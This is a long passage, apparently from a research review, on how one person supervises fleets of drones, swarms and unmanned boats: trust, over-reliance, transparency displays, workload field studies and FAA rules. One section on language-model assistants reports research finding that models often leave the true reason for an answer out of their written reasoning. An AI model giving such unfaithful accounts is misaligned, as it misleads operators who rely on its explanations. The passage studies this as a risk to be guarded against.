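This suggests that a few sentences during training can change how well someone supervises several vehicles. The result comes from only part of a group of 48, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The effect also depends on the algorithm's weaknesses. If the algorithm had planned better than people could, unfavourable comments might have led operators to interfere with good plans. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) cites simulated foraging missions in which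 even simple autonomous swarms outperformed swarms whose low-level actions a person controlled.

The comments also did not help operators tell a bad plan from a good one. At best, they brought operators' average trust closer to the level the algorithm warranted.

Intervening more often does not always improve performance. Clare also analysed data from pairs of operators who directed 24 simulated search robots and could drive any robot by hand. Those who took over most often performed no better than those who took over moderately often, and they reported more time pressure. In the replanning experiment described earlier, gamers cooperated more with the software and performed better. Willingness to accept a computer's plan may therefore help when the software prompts operators for frequent decisions but hurt when its plans need correcting.

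### Trust based on reliability or on understanding

Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass studied 32 people who supervised a simulated swarm of unmanned aircraft on foraging missions. The swarm recommended whether to collect each potential target, and the researchers varied how often the recommendations were right. Greater reliability led people to accept more of the correct recommendations but reject fewer of the wrong ones. Reliability had no significant effect on how quickly they responded.

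An operator can get worse at catching a swarm's mistakes and the mission can still go better if the swarm makes fewer of them. Suppose a swarm makes 100 recommendations, 60 of them right, and the operator rejects 80% of the 40 wrong ones. Eight bad recommendations get through. If 90 are right and the operator rejects only half of the 10 wrong ones, five get through. Whether the lower rejection rate is over-reliance depends on how much each mistake matters and how much time it would take to catch more of them.

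The statistical analysis also indicated that reliability affected reliance partly by changing trust, which supports Lee and See's account. However, the researchers varied reliability but only measured trust, so another factor that varied with trust could explain part of the link.

In a related paper, also with 32 participants, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass separated trust based on the swarm's reliability from trust based on its transparency, meaning how far people could see what it was doing and why. Both kinds of trust were associated with more reliance and faster responses, but people rejected fewer wrong recommendations when their trust was based on reliability and more when it was based on transparency. These are correlations, but the difference is plausible. If boat 5's plan relies on an old weather report, an operator who can see this has a reason to doubt the plan, whereas one who trusts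 the boat because it has been right all week has no way to tell when it is wrong.

People may find it hard to judge how well a large group of vehicles is performing. *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots with Varied Levels* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) compared a swarm whose headings a person chose, a swarm that a search algorithm redirected, and a mix of the two. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms with Varied Levels* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020) found that people tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics because they couldn't clearly perceive how well it was doing its task. A swarm that stays in neat formation could therefore look competent while searching the wrong area.

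The 2020 paper also presents models that predict trust from an operator's behaviour, one for each level of autonomy. Their error was lower than an existing model's by up to 39.6% under manual control and 28.8% under full autonomy. A station could use such a model to estimate trust without interrupting the operator to ask, but determining whether that trust was excessive would require separate data on the swarm's performance.

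One unreliable vehicle can also lower trust in the others, which researchers call the pull-down effect. In an online experiment, *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* found that people were less willing to rely on a swarm as more of its robots degraded, even after accounting for how many targets the swarm found. Experience may help. PsyPost reports that experienced pilots could tell reliable unmanned aircraft from unreliable ones (*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*).

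An operator is sometimes right to distrust the whole fleet after one vehicle fails. If one of five boats misses a kayak because of a flaw in its detection software, the operator should also watch the other four more closely, since they run the same software. If the cause was salt on that boat's lens, extra checks on the others waste time. A display that shows each vehicle's record and the cause of each failure would help the operator tell these cases apart.

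### What transparency means in practice

The most common proposal for preventing over-reliance is to show operators more of what the software is doing. Jessie Chen, who led much of the RoboLeader work described earlier, set out a model for this with her colleagues in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Its three levels parallel Endsley's levels of situation awareness. The examples below apply them to a proposed search in the invented fleet.

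| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's goals, current state and proposed actions | Send boat 4 to search the channel, arriving at 12:10 |
| 2 | The reasons for the proposal and the limits it has to respect | Boat 4 is the only free boat with a working sonar and enough fuel |
| 3 | The expected outcome and how uncertain it is | The search should end at 12:50, but the current reading is three hours old |

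With level 1 alone, an operator can see the plan but has little basis for judging it. Level 2 lets the operator spot a false assumption, such as that boat 5's sonar is broken when a mechanic has just reported that it works again. Level 3 shows what the plan depends on, so an operator who knows that the tide has turned can ask for a new estimate.

Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty participants managed simulated air, ground and sea vehicles. For each mission, the software offered two plans and recommended one. Each person completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In every set of eight, the recommended plan was wrong three times because the software had not accounted for outside information, such as the commander's intent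 or an intelligence report.

The study measured both correct acceptances, where participants chose the recommended plan when it was right, and correct rejections, where they chose the other plan when the recommendation was wrong. Using both measures separates good judgment from simple agreement, because someone who always accepted the recommendation would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. As transparency increased, participants improved on both measures and reported more trust, so in this case more trust did not mean more over-reliance.

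Transparency did not slow people down or increase their workload, as measured by questionnaires and eye measurements. This is encouraging because extra information takes time to read. Reading the reasons may have saved as much time as it took, since participants would otherwise have had to work out why the software recommended one plan.

However, the experiment's conditions favoured transparency. The software was wrong in three missions out of eight, so participants had a strong reason to examine every recommendation. An operator whose software is wrong once in 1,000 plans may stop reading the reasons. Participants also had information that the software lacked, so they could check its reasons. If boat 4's sonar has failed but still reports that it works, a clear statement that boat 4 was chosen for its sonar will make the plan look better than it is to an operator who doesn't know this. Finally,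 participants considered one decision at a time, whereas a fleet operator may have several alerts waiting.

Wright and colleagues (2016) found that adding information could also do harm. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, participants guided a convoy of three simulated vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages. The RoboLeader agent suggested route changes and was right about two-thirds of the time. One group saw no reasons for its suggestions, another saw the reasons, and a third saw the reasons and when the underlying information had arrived.

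The group that saw the reasons for the software's suggestions performed better than the group that didn't, and accepted fewer wrong suggestions. When participants also saw the times of the reports, performance fell and automation bias rose again. This is surprising, because the age of a report should matter to a route decision. It probably happened because the times were ambiguous. A participant who saw that a threat report was several hours old still had to decide whether the threat had gone, and may have found it easier to accept the software's suggestion.

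The two experiments are compatible. In both, people made better decisions when they could see why the software recommended something. Mercado and colleagues added predictions and uncertainty that were directly relevant to choosing the better plan, whereas Wright and colleagues added a fact that participants had to interpret. For boat 4, "current reading is three hours old" may be less useful than "if the current has strengthened by one knot, the search will end at 13:20". Designers should still test the wording on operators, including when the software is wrong.

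### Assistants built on language models

Language models make it easy to generate explanations for any plan. In *TACOS*, Nazzari, Rubinacci and Lovera (2025) describe a system that uses a language model to turn one pilot's ordinary-language instructions into plans for several drones. They demonstrated it on real drones and tested what each part of the software contributed. These tests are evidence that the software can coordinate the drones, but they don't show whether a pilot would notice that a plausible plan was based on a misunderstanding.

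A fluent explanation may not give the real reason for a plan. Anthropic researchers tested this outside vehicle control in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but an operator could not easily tell whether they do.

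If a language model writes that it chose boat 4 for its fuel, that reason could be false, and the operator could trust the plan more because of it. The station can reduce this risk by taking facts from the vehicles. It could show boat 4's measured fuel beside the amount the route requires, calculated by ordinary software, and use the model's text only for questions these figures don't answer.

Experimenters could adapt Mercado and colleagues' design by giving operators a mix of sound plans and plans based on a misreading of the instruction, all with equally fluent explanations. They could then count how often operators accept the sound plans and reject the others. Satisfaction ratings would be a poor substitute, since people might prefer the assistant whose mistakes are hardest to notice.

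### Training with failures

Operators who train only on working automation learn to expect it to work. Bahner and colleagues therefore exposed some participants to failures of the diagnostic software during training and only told the others that failures could happen. Those who had experienced failures later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, but they still didn't check everything, so the training reduced complacency without eliminating it.

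Exposing operators to failures during training has some of the best evidence of any remedy, because the researchers controlled the training and measured what people did afterwards. But the evidence came from a process-control simulator and shows little about how long the benefit lasts. An operator who sees three failures in training and none in the next six months could easily return to over-reliance.

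Failure training also needs variety. If every training fault is a frozen temperature reading, operators may learn to check little besides temperatures. For the invented fleet, it would make sense to include a wrong position, a missed kayak and a sensible-looking plan that breaks an order, along with normal runs in which the software's advice is correct. Training on failures alone could instead make operators distrust the software.

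### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation adjusts, during a mission, how much the software does. Hussein and Abbass distinguish three ways of deciding when to make an adjustment. In an adaptable system the operator decides, which adds another task. In an adaptive system the software decides, which spares the operator that task but takes away some of their authority. A mixed-initiative system shares the decision, for example by leaving it to the operator except when time is too short.

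It is hard to choose what should trigger software to take over more of the operator's work. The trigger could be an event, such as several vehicles raising alerts at once, but an experienced operator might be coping well. It could instead be the operator's mistakes or heart rate, which reflect the operator's state more directly but can mislead. Porat and colleagues cite research by Wilson and Russell in which adjusting the automation to each person had more potential benefit than using thresholds based on group averages. They also describe an Air Force interface that let pilots switch between four control modes, from manual flying to plays. The results were promising, but participants wanted to use several modes within a single task.

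Most of this work aims to prevent overload, which can conflict with preventing over-reliance. If the station starts approving routes for boats 1 to 5 because the operator is overloaded, the operator checks fewer routes just when a mistake is hardest to catch. That may still be the best choice in a storm, but the operator needs to know which routes the software approved and should review them afterwards.

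Software could counter complacency by handing work back when the operator has time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 by returning an automated monitoring task to people for ten minutes partway through a session. When the automation resumed, these participants detected more of its failures than those who had no manual period. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this benefit in a computer model of human performance, which offers a possible explanation but no new observations of people.

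### Planned manual checks

A planned check applies the same idea without a complicated trigger. At set times, the operator compares the position, camera view and engine readings of a vehicle that has raised no alert. The operator should look at this raw data before seeing the software's assessment, since otherwise they could get into the habit of accepting the assessment without checking the data.

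Checks take time from other work. In the earlier queue example, alerts occupy the operator for 32 minutes an hour. If a check takes two minutes, as the health checks did with the improved display that Porat and colleagues tested, checking all eight vehicles every hour adds 16 minutes. The operator is then busy 80% of the time, and if checks join the same queue, the average time an alert waits rises from 2.3 minutes to 8 minutes. Checking each vehicle every two hours instead would reduce that wait to 4 minutes. Letting alerts interrupt checks would bring it back to 2.3 minutes, although the operator would lose some time resuming each interrupted check.

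Checks are more useful where the software is more likely to miss something. An operator may need to check Boat 1's cameras every few minutes in a busy harbour, but could leave an aircraft circling over empty water unchecked for an hour. Varying the times a little would also stop the operator from treating the periods between checks as safe.

The station can test whether checks work by occasionally displaying a simulated fault without an alert. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. If the operator misses the simulated fault, the station reveals it and records the miss. This measures over-reliance much more directly than a questionnaire. The station must remove the simulated fault at once if a real problem occurs.

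Simulated faults also give operators a reason to look more often. If the station adds three simulated faults for every real silent one, the apparent fault rate quadruples, and the earlier formula implies that an operator who treats them all as real should check twice as often. Adding them for this purpose is worthwhile only if operators would otherwise check too rarely, so the designer first needs to measure how often they look.

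## What has happened when one person supervised a large or working fleet?

Most of the experiments described so far used ten or fewer vehicles in a simulator. There is less evidence about larger fleets, but two studies led by Julie Adams at Oregon State University give detailed measurements. In one, a commander sent out about a hundred real and simulated robots in a single session. In the other, pilots from a delivery company supervised an average of 76 simulated drones. The operators coped in both studies, but their jobs had little in common.

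### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran six field exercises in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which developed robot swarms for use in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports workload measurements for the people who commanded one team's swarm in the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and wheeled robots searched a mock town for a high-value target. Printed tags stood in for people, clues and bombs, and some tags could disable a vehicle until a "medic" revived it.

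The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. Most orders were "tactics", which work much like the plays described earlier. The commander might order surveillance of a building, and the software would pick nearby vehicles with suitable cameras. The team also prepared a mission plan in advance, so the commander could launch a whole phase with a few commands. In an Oregon State University press release, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

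Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, and each used the interface for three to eight hours a week. On the main test days they had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus 30 to 125 simulated ones.

The figure of 100 counts the different vehicles deployed over a session. On November 16, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different ones. They were not all moving at once, because drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes and the mock enemy disabled many vehicles soon after launch. One person can evidently deploy a hundred vehicles this way, but supervising a hundred moving at once would be harder.

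The commander also had help from team members who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries, ran the software that passed orders to the vehicles, and walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones. A second OFFSET team divided the work differently. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles, including a swarm operator and a swarm health engineer, and the team's "commander" planned the mission but did not directly command the swarm. Whether one person ran the swarm therefore depends on which jobs count as running it.

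### What overloaded the commanders

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined these into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in overload, which amounts to about 31 minutes in 17 hours. Adams and colleagues give 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal scores. Workload reached the overload threshold at least once in eight of the 12 sessions, and the longest unbroken spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

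Overload was concentrated in a few difficult periods. On November 16, distinguished visitors were watching, and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. When vehicles blocked one another near the launch area, the commander would normally have waited for the blockage to clear without intervention, but began giving new orders early to get the swarm moving. About 16% of the scores indicated overload while the visitors watched, compared with 5% afterwards.

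The longest spell came the next day, when the swarm was barely operating. The mobile network linking the vehicles kept failing, so the team restarted the software with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander repeatedly tried to issue orders that did not work. The score averaged 65 during this spell. A smaller fleet would probably not have helped much, because the commander was dealing with one broken system rather than many vehicles.

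A more dangerous problem followed later in the same session, when the team launched real drones in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour and some began falling out of the sky. The commander's display was not receiving vehicle positions, so the commander could not order the others home until the connection was working again, about six minutes after launch. In supervision by exception, a failure like this removes both the alerts and the ability to act on them.

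Losing confidence in the software's choices also caused overload. One commander described feeling "red lined" when having to select vehicles by hand. The fleet mixed real and simulated drones, and the software would assign either kind to a task. At one point the commander had to pick only simulated drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. A play saves time only if the operator can let the software assign the vehicles.

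The workload scores are uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of another task. This probably hid peaks in a highly visual job. Stress, however, inflated the scores by raising heart rate and breathing. On the visitors' day, estimated physical workload twice passed 60, although the commander was not active enough to explain it. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33, while the sensor-based scores averaged 47. Overload probably came in short spells, but the 3.1% figure is rough.

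On the last day, both commanders worked at once and split the town between them. The team had 140 real vehicles in the launch area, its largest number, yet the commander who wore the sensors never reached overload. This was one session with repeated network failures, so it is weak evidence for adding a second person. It shows that a clear division of territory can work, although the two had to coordinate aloud when both sent vehicles to the same side.

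### Seventy-six delivery drones

Pilots in command (PICs) at Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, already supervise several aircraft each. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), seven of these pilots used the company's usual interface and a simulator. The researchers excluded one pilot because the simulator had the wrong settings.

The simulated drones flew from bases called "nests" across an area of 37 by 20 miles around Dallas and Fort Worth. In the first session, three of the six remaining pilots had ten nests and the other three had 24. Both groups had similar numbers of drones in the air. In the second session, later the same day, all six pilots had 24 nests and many more drones.

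| | 10 nests, fewer drones | 24 nests, fewer drones | 24 nests, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload measured by sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Pilots' own workload ratings | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct situation-awareness answers | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

Workload did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger fleets in routine operation, and the average never approached the overload threshold of 60. (The average of 76 drones combines two quite different weeks. Pilots in the first week had about 90 drones in the air and those in the second about 62, for reasons the researchers could not find. Measured workload was similar in both.)

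Each hour-long session had six ten-minute parts, always in the same order. Three were routine. Between them, one crewed aircraft came near the drones, then two did, and finally the weather turned bad. Workload rose slightly with one aircraft, but with two it was no higher than in the routine parts, perhaps because the pilots had already dealt with a similar problem.

The pilots had very few decisions to make because software assigned the orders and flew the deliveries. A pilot could pause the system, which stopped new drones from leaving, or order drones to land immediately, but the experiment excluded the landing option. The pilots' main decision was therefore whether the whole fleet should keep launching.

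Eye tracking supports this description. The pilots spent 57% of the recorded viewing time on the display showing crewed aircraft. They looked at Wing's own display for an average of 11.4 minutes per session with the smaller fleets and 9.6 minutes with the larger one, or about 24 seconds and eight seconds per drone in the air. The pilots were supervising a delivery service and the airspace around it, and gave individual drones little attention.

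### The model that predicted overload

Before looking at the measurements, it helps to know what a standard workload model would predict. The modelling tool the researchers used, IMPRINT Pro, normally adds the same amount of workload for every extra drone. Adams and colleagues thought this unrealistic for aircraft that fly themselves, and replaced it with

$$w = a(1 + r\ln n)$$

Here $w$ is the workload of monitoring $n$ drones, $a$ is the workload of monitoring one, and $r$ sets how fast workload grows. The logarithm reflects the idea that people search a display more efficiently as it fills up, so each extra drone adds less work than the one before. The researchers set $r$ at 0.5, drawing on OFFSET and a project for the Federal Aviation Administration, so each doubling of the fleet adds about 0.35$a$ to the workload.

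Going from 29 drones to 76 raises $w$ by 18%, from 2.68$a$ to 3.17$a$. Under the tool's usual assumption, workload would grow to 2.6 times its starting value.

Even this gentler model greatly overestimated workload. With the work of handling crewed aircraft, weather and the experiment's own questions included, it predicted an average workload of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, both far into overload and around three times what the sensors measured. For two crewed aircraft with the larger fleet, it predicted 119, although measured workload was low in that part of the session.

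Adams and colleagues blame the limits of the tool and the lack of accurate models for this kind of work. A lower value of $a$ would reduce the predictions, but they would still rise by 18% with the larger fleet, whereas measured workload hardly changed. The eye-tracking results suggest that this is because the formula describes someone who searches through the drones, while these pilots mostly watched crewed aircraft, whose number does not increase when drones are added.

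Anyone who had used the model to limit how many delivery drones a pilot may supervise would have rejected even the fleet of 27. The conference paper *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025) examines whether the number of aircraft per person drives workload when the aircraft are highly autonomous.

### Does the study debunk the older theory?

Wing's results support the conclusion that experienced pilots doing this job could go from supervising about 29 drones to 76 for an hour without a noticeable rise in workload. The Wing report goes too far in claiming that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that supervising more aircraft harms a pilot's performance.

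The older theory, at least in the form of fan-out, already allows for this result, because Wing's drones needed almost no individual attention.

None of the planned problems was a fault in a drone. Crewed aircraft and bad weather affect the whole fleet, and a pilot pauses 76 drones with the same command as 27. Faults would create more work as the number of drones grew. If each drone raised an alert once in ten flight hours, and each alert took two minutes to handle, the alerts would take up about six minutes of every hour with 29 drones and about 15 minutes with 76. If each drone raised an alert every hour, 29 drones would create 58 minutes of work per hour, and 76 would create more than two and a half hours.

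The order of the sessions is a more serious problem for the comparison. Every pilot had the larger fleet second, after an hour of practice, so familiarity with the task could have offset any extra work from the added drones. Practice clearly had some effect, because with 24 nests and fewer drones, measured workload fell from 34.2 in the first routine part to 24.5 in the last. Several pilots also said they had not known what to expect at first.

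By the last routine part of each session, when the pilots had settled in, the average workload score was 27.7 for the larger fleet, against 25.3 and 24.5 for the smaller ones. The gap of about three points is well within ordinary variation, and all three scores are far from overload. But the gap is also consistent with a small effect of fleet size that showed once the advantage of practice had shrunk. Reversing the order of the fleets for half the pilots would have helped separate the effect of fleet size from that of practice.

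Six pilots are also too few to rule out a medium-sized effect. The researchers calculated that six would give them an 89% chance of detecting one, but this depended on assumptions about how consistent each pilot's measurements would be. The pilots all came from one company, Wing, so the result may not apply to pilots in general. Wing also supplied the simulator and some of the staff, so it would be useful for a group without ties to the company to repeat the study.

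Adams and colleagues described this as a first phase to provide a baseline, and they deliberately varied factors they expected to have little effect. The second phase should test the limits much better, because it is supposed to vary factors they expect to make the job harder, such as the size of the area, the density of drones in it and the differences in terrain. In July 2025, Adams was still presenting the first-phase results.

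### The weather change that pilots missed

Only the change in the weather clearly caused trouble. The pilots were supposed to notice it and pause the fleet for the rest of the session. The weather appeared as a line of coded text in a corner of one screen. In the first session, the important change, which came without an alert, was from "16012KT" to "17022KT", meaning the wind had risen from 12 knots to 22.

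About two minutes later, the pilots were asked whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes. Anyone who had already paused the fleet could correctly answer "no". Four of the six pilots answered incorrectly, most likely because they had not noticed the new weather. Three were still wrong when asked a similar question more than five minutes after the weather changed.

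The pilots scored more than 92% overall, but the published percentages imply 12 wrong answers out of 216, and nine of those concerned the weather. In the first session, they wrongly answered seven of the 12 questions that depended on noticing the weather.

Pilots could also score well on the test while noticing little. Each session had 18 questions, and the right answer to nearly all the questions about the system's status was "no". A pilot who correctly identified the crewed aircraft, answered "no" every time and never noticed the weather would have scored 16 out of 18, or 89%. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a pilot would catch the one change that required action.

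The pilots were not overloaded, and most of them knew roughly when to expect an update. The researchers did not tell the first two pilots the timing, but at least two others knew it and still answered wrongly. The weather text received only 3% of all fixations, the brief pauses in which the eyes take in information. Sailors in the Navy's boat simulator had similar trouble with vessels that appeared only on video.

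Software can easily check a wind speed, unlike a vessel on video. It could compare the 22 knots with the fleet's operating limit and sound an alert within seconds. The missed weather is therefore one of the better arguments for supervision by exception, although no group in the study had such an alert. The test was also somewhat artificial. The pilots' normal weather tools show live conditions, which the researchers could not alter, so they presented the weather as plain text on a slide.

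In the second session, when the weather changed to low cloud, only two answers about the weather were wrong. The pilots had probably learned to expect bad weather near the end, which an operator on a real shift would have no reason to do.

### When the limit was about ten drones

A study of building inspection reached a much lower limit. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) had six professional drone pilots supervise simulated fleets of up to 15 drones scanning the outside of buildings. The pilots wore a headset that showed the buildings and drones as a small three-dimensional model. They could let a drone follow its planned route, edit the route, or fly the drone by hand while the others continued on their own.

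The researchers froze the simulation to ask about the mission and the drones' safety. They concluded that pilots could supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. With more drones, mental workload rose and the pilots began to wait for something to go wrong before looking at a drone.

The pilots adopted supervision by exception without being told to, because they could no longer keep up with continuous monitoring. This is a sensible way to cope, but it is different from working with a system designed for supervision by exception from the start. FleetScape did have alerts, with sounds for warnings and for events such as a landing. Testing whether pilots could have supervised more than ten drones by relying on those alerts from the beginning would require a group trained to work that way.

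The FleetScape limit of ten and Wing's 76 are compatible because the pilots had different jobs. A FleetScape pilot had to follow each drone's progress around a building and sometimes take the controls, while a Wing pilot mainly decided whether to pause the fleet. Each study had only six pilots, but the difference in their jobs explains such a large gap better than any plausible difference between the two groups.

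Helping a pilot with one drone can make it harder to supervise the rest. In an earlier version of FleetScape, when a pilot selected a drone, the model automatically centred on it, turned, zoomed in and followed it. Pilots could take control faster, but they complained that they lost track of the wider mission. The designers replaced this view change with a gentler zoom and a marker above the selected drone. In the invented fleet, an alert from boat 2 should likewise open that boat's details without hiding the other seven vehicles.

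### Passing a sick aircraft to someone else

One way to supervise a large fleet is to get help with the hardest exceptions. The m:N Working Group (2025) brings together officials, companies and researchers to study flights in which *m* people share responsibility for *N* aircraft. At its July 2025 meeting at NASA's Langley Research Center, Mike Politowicz described Langley's plan to let an operator hand an "unhealthy" aircraft to a colleague, who then concentrates on that aircraft alone.

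This would stop one long repair from holding up every other alert, but only if someone is free to take the aircraft. A colleague supervising eight vehicles, as in the earlier queue example, is already busy 53% of the time, so about that share of handoffs would reach them in the middle of other work. The share would be higher in a storm, when both fleets have trouble at once. A spare operator with no fleet would be more dependable, but paying for one would cancel some of the savings.

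Handoffs also take time, because the new operator has to learn what has happened to the aircraft and what the first operator has tried. Chris Lyman, who leads an Army branch working on autonomy, told the group that military handoffs add a security problem, because the system must verify that the new person is allowed to control the aircraft and that nobody has tampered with it. Politowicz's plan lets an operator keep an aircraft when the task is quick, which seems right, since handing over a drone that needs 30 seconds of attention would probably take longer than fixing the problem.

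Adams also told the meeting that communication requirements had affected workload and performance in swarm operations more than the number of aircraft had. The Fort Campbell results fit this, since the commander there had to talk to team members constantly and cope with a failing network. But fleet size, conversation and technical faults varied together in the field, so we can't tell from those sessions how much each contributed.

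### Accidents with the Navy's unmanned boats

Evidence from unmanned boats at sea is much more limited, and some of it comes from accidents. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an unmanned boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before. While officials tried to fix the software, a second unmanned boat hit it, rode up over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies built the two boats. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing that boat's captain into the water. The captain was rescued.

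An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. This account doesn't establish what the operators saw or did wrong. We also don't know how many boats each person was responsible for or whether an alert sounded in time, so the accidents aren't evidence that one person had too many boats.

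The collision does show why an alert about one vehicle may need to go to people other than its operator. If boat 4 in the invented fleet stalls, its operator needs to restart it, but anyone with a vehicle heading toward it needs to act sooner. At 20 knots, a boat 300 metres away would arrive in about 29 seconds, which is too little time for an operator to diagnose the stalled engine first. The software should therefore treat the stopped boat as an obstacle and turn the approaching boat away without waiting for approval.

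### Claims of one person controlling hundreds

Manufacturers and state media have claimed much larger fleets than these. In 2025, the American defence company L3Harris presented its AMORPHOUS software as a way to control thousands of unmanned vehicles through one interface. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. Neither claim came with published measurements of workload or missed events, so both are better treated as descriptions of what the software is supposed to do.

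They may still be true in a narrow sense. The Wing report gives drone light shows as a compelling example of one person managing many aircraft. In a light show, hundreds of drones follow paths planned and checked in advance, usually over an area closed to the public. One person can start and stop the show, and a drone that fails can simply drop out of the formation. But if a drone fails on a search or delivery, someone may have to find out where it came down, decide whether it has put anyone in danger and send another to finish its job.

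## What do the rules require of the person in charge?

In the United States, each person may fly only one small drone at a time by default, so one person needs special permission to run a drone light show. At sea, no international rule limits how many vessels one person may supervise, but every vessel must keep a proper look-out at all times. The one-drone limit and the look-out requirement both fit continuous monitoring much better than supervision by exception.

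### One small drone per person

eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), the federal aviation regulations for most civil drones under 55 pounds, forbids anyone to fly, command or act as a visual observer for more than one unmanned aircraft at a time. Each flight has a remote pilot in command, who is "directly responsible" for it. The pilot or an observer must be able to see the aircraft throughout the flight without binoculars, well enough to tell its altitude and direction and to notice other traffic.

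The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive the one-aircraft limit and the line-of-sight rule. Applicants must describe the operation in full and show that it can be safe, and the FAA may add conditions. Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application* reports that the firm has obtained waivers for light shows and for swarms that spray crops. It also reproduces a sample application that the FAA wrote for a small group of identical eight-rotor drones, and warns that the sample covers only the hazards of that scenario. Light shows and crop spraying are fairly easy cases, so a waiver for either is weak evidence that one person could safely supervise as many drones over a busy city.

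Waivers also have two limits that matter for larger fleets. The FAA can't waive the line-of-sight rule for someone carrying other people's goods for pay, so delivery companies need a different kind of approval. Wing, for example, flies as an air carrier, and Part 107 does not apply to air carriers. The FAA also can't waive the pilot's direct responsibility, so a waiver that raises the limit from one drone to 100 leaves the pilot directly responsible for all 100.

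One person is responsible even when the pilot works for a company. According to DroneLife (2025), waivers for company-wide operations had to be in one person's name, which made that person responsible and liable for those operations.

Many businesses would like a higher limit. ASSURE (2021), a university research alliance that works for the FAA, listed package delivery, precision agriculture, wildland firefighting and infrastructure inspection among the uses that would benefit. Researchers have been more cautious. In a white paper published by NASA (2025), a subgroup of the m:N Working Group declined to recommend how to integrate such flights into airspace shared with other aircraft because it believed more research and testing were needed first.

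### What Part 108 would change

The FAA's proposed Part 108, published on August 7, 2025, would replace waivers with standing rules for flights beyond the operator's sight. Congress gave the agency 16 months from that date to issue a final rule, so the deadline was December 7, 2026. As the deadline approached, the final text was still under review at the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which had been reviewing it since July 10, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Until the FAA publishes that text, the proposal is the best guide to what the final rule will require.

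Riskier operations, such as those with larger fleets or heavier aircraft, would need a certificate. The FAA's fact sheet describes two positions that a certified operator would have to fill. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including compliance with the rules and staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep them safe. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate.

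The proposal sets no fixed number of aircraft per coordinator. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones case by case, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight"). According to Autonomy Global (2025), a company could not assign coordinators more aircraft than they could safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions.

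This is better than a single ratio because capacity varies so much with the job, but the answer depends heavily on which emergency the company plans for. In the earlier queue example, a company that tested only an average hour would conclude that eight vehicles were manageable, while one that tested the squall might not. Averages also looked fine in the Wing study, even though most pilots missed the first change in the weather.

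The proposal would also limit how coordinators can intervene. They would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of flying the aircraft directly, and industry groups and many operators object to losing manual control (DLA Piper, 2025). The FAA's approach makes sense for a large delivery fleet, because a coordinator who steers one drone by hand can't attend to the other 75. The objection is stronger for a single drone inspecting a bridge, where the person has nothing else to watch and may see a cable that the software has missed, but might have no command that would avoid it.

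People also disagree about whether the new positions make responsibility clearer. AirData, which sells drone software, describes the change as moving responsibility for compliance from individual pilots to the organisation. AUVSI, an industry association, welcomes the two roles in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* as a way to make accountability clear. DroneXL (2025) sets out an alternative that would keep a single remote pilot in command for simple, low-risk flights, also to make accountability clear.

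Both views can be right, depending on the number of drones. When one pilot flies one drone, adding a supervisor mostly means that another person can be blamed. In an operation with 76 drones, the most important decisions include how many coordinators are on shift and which alerts the software raises, and a coordinator may not control either.

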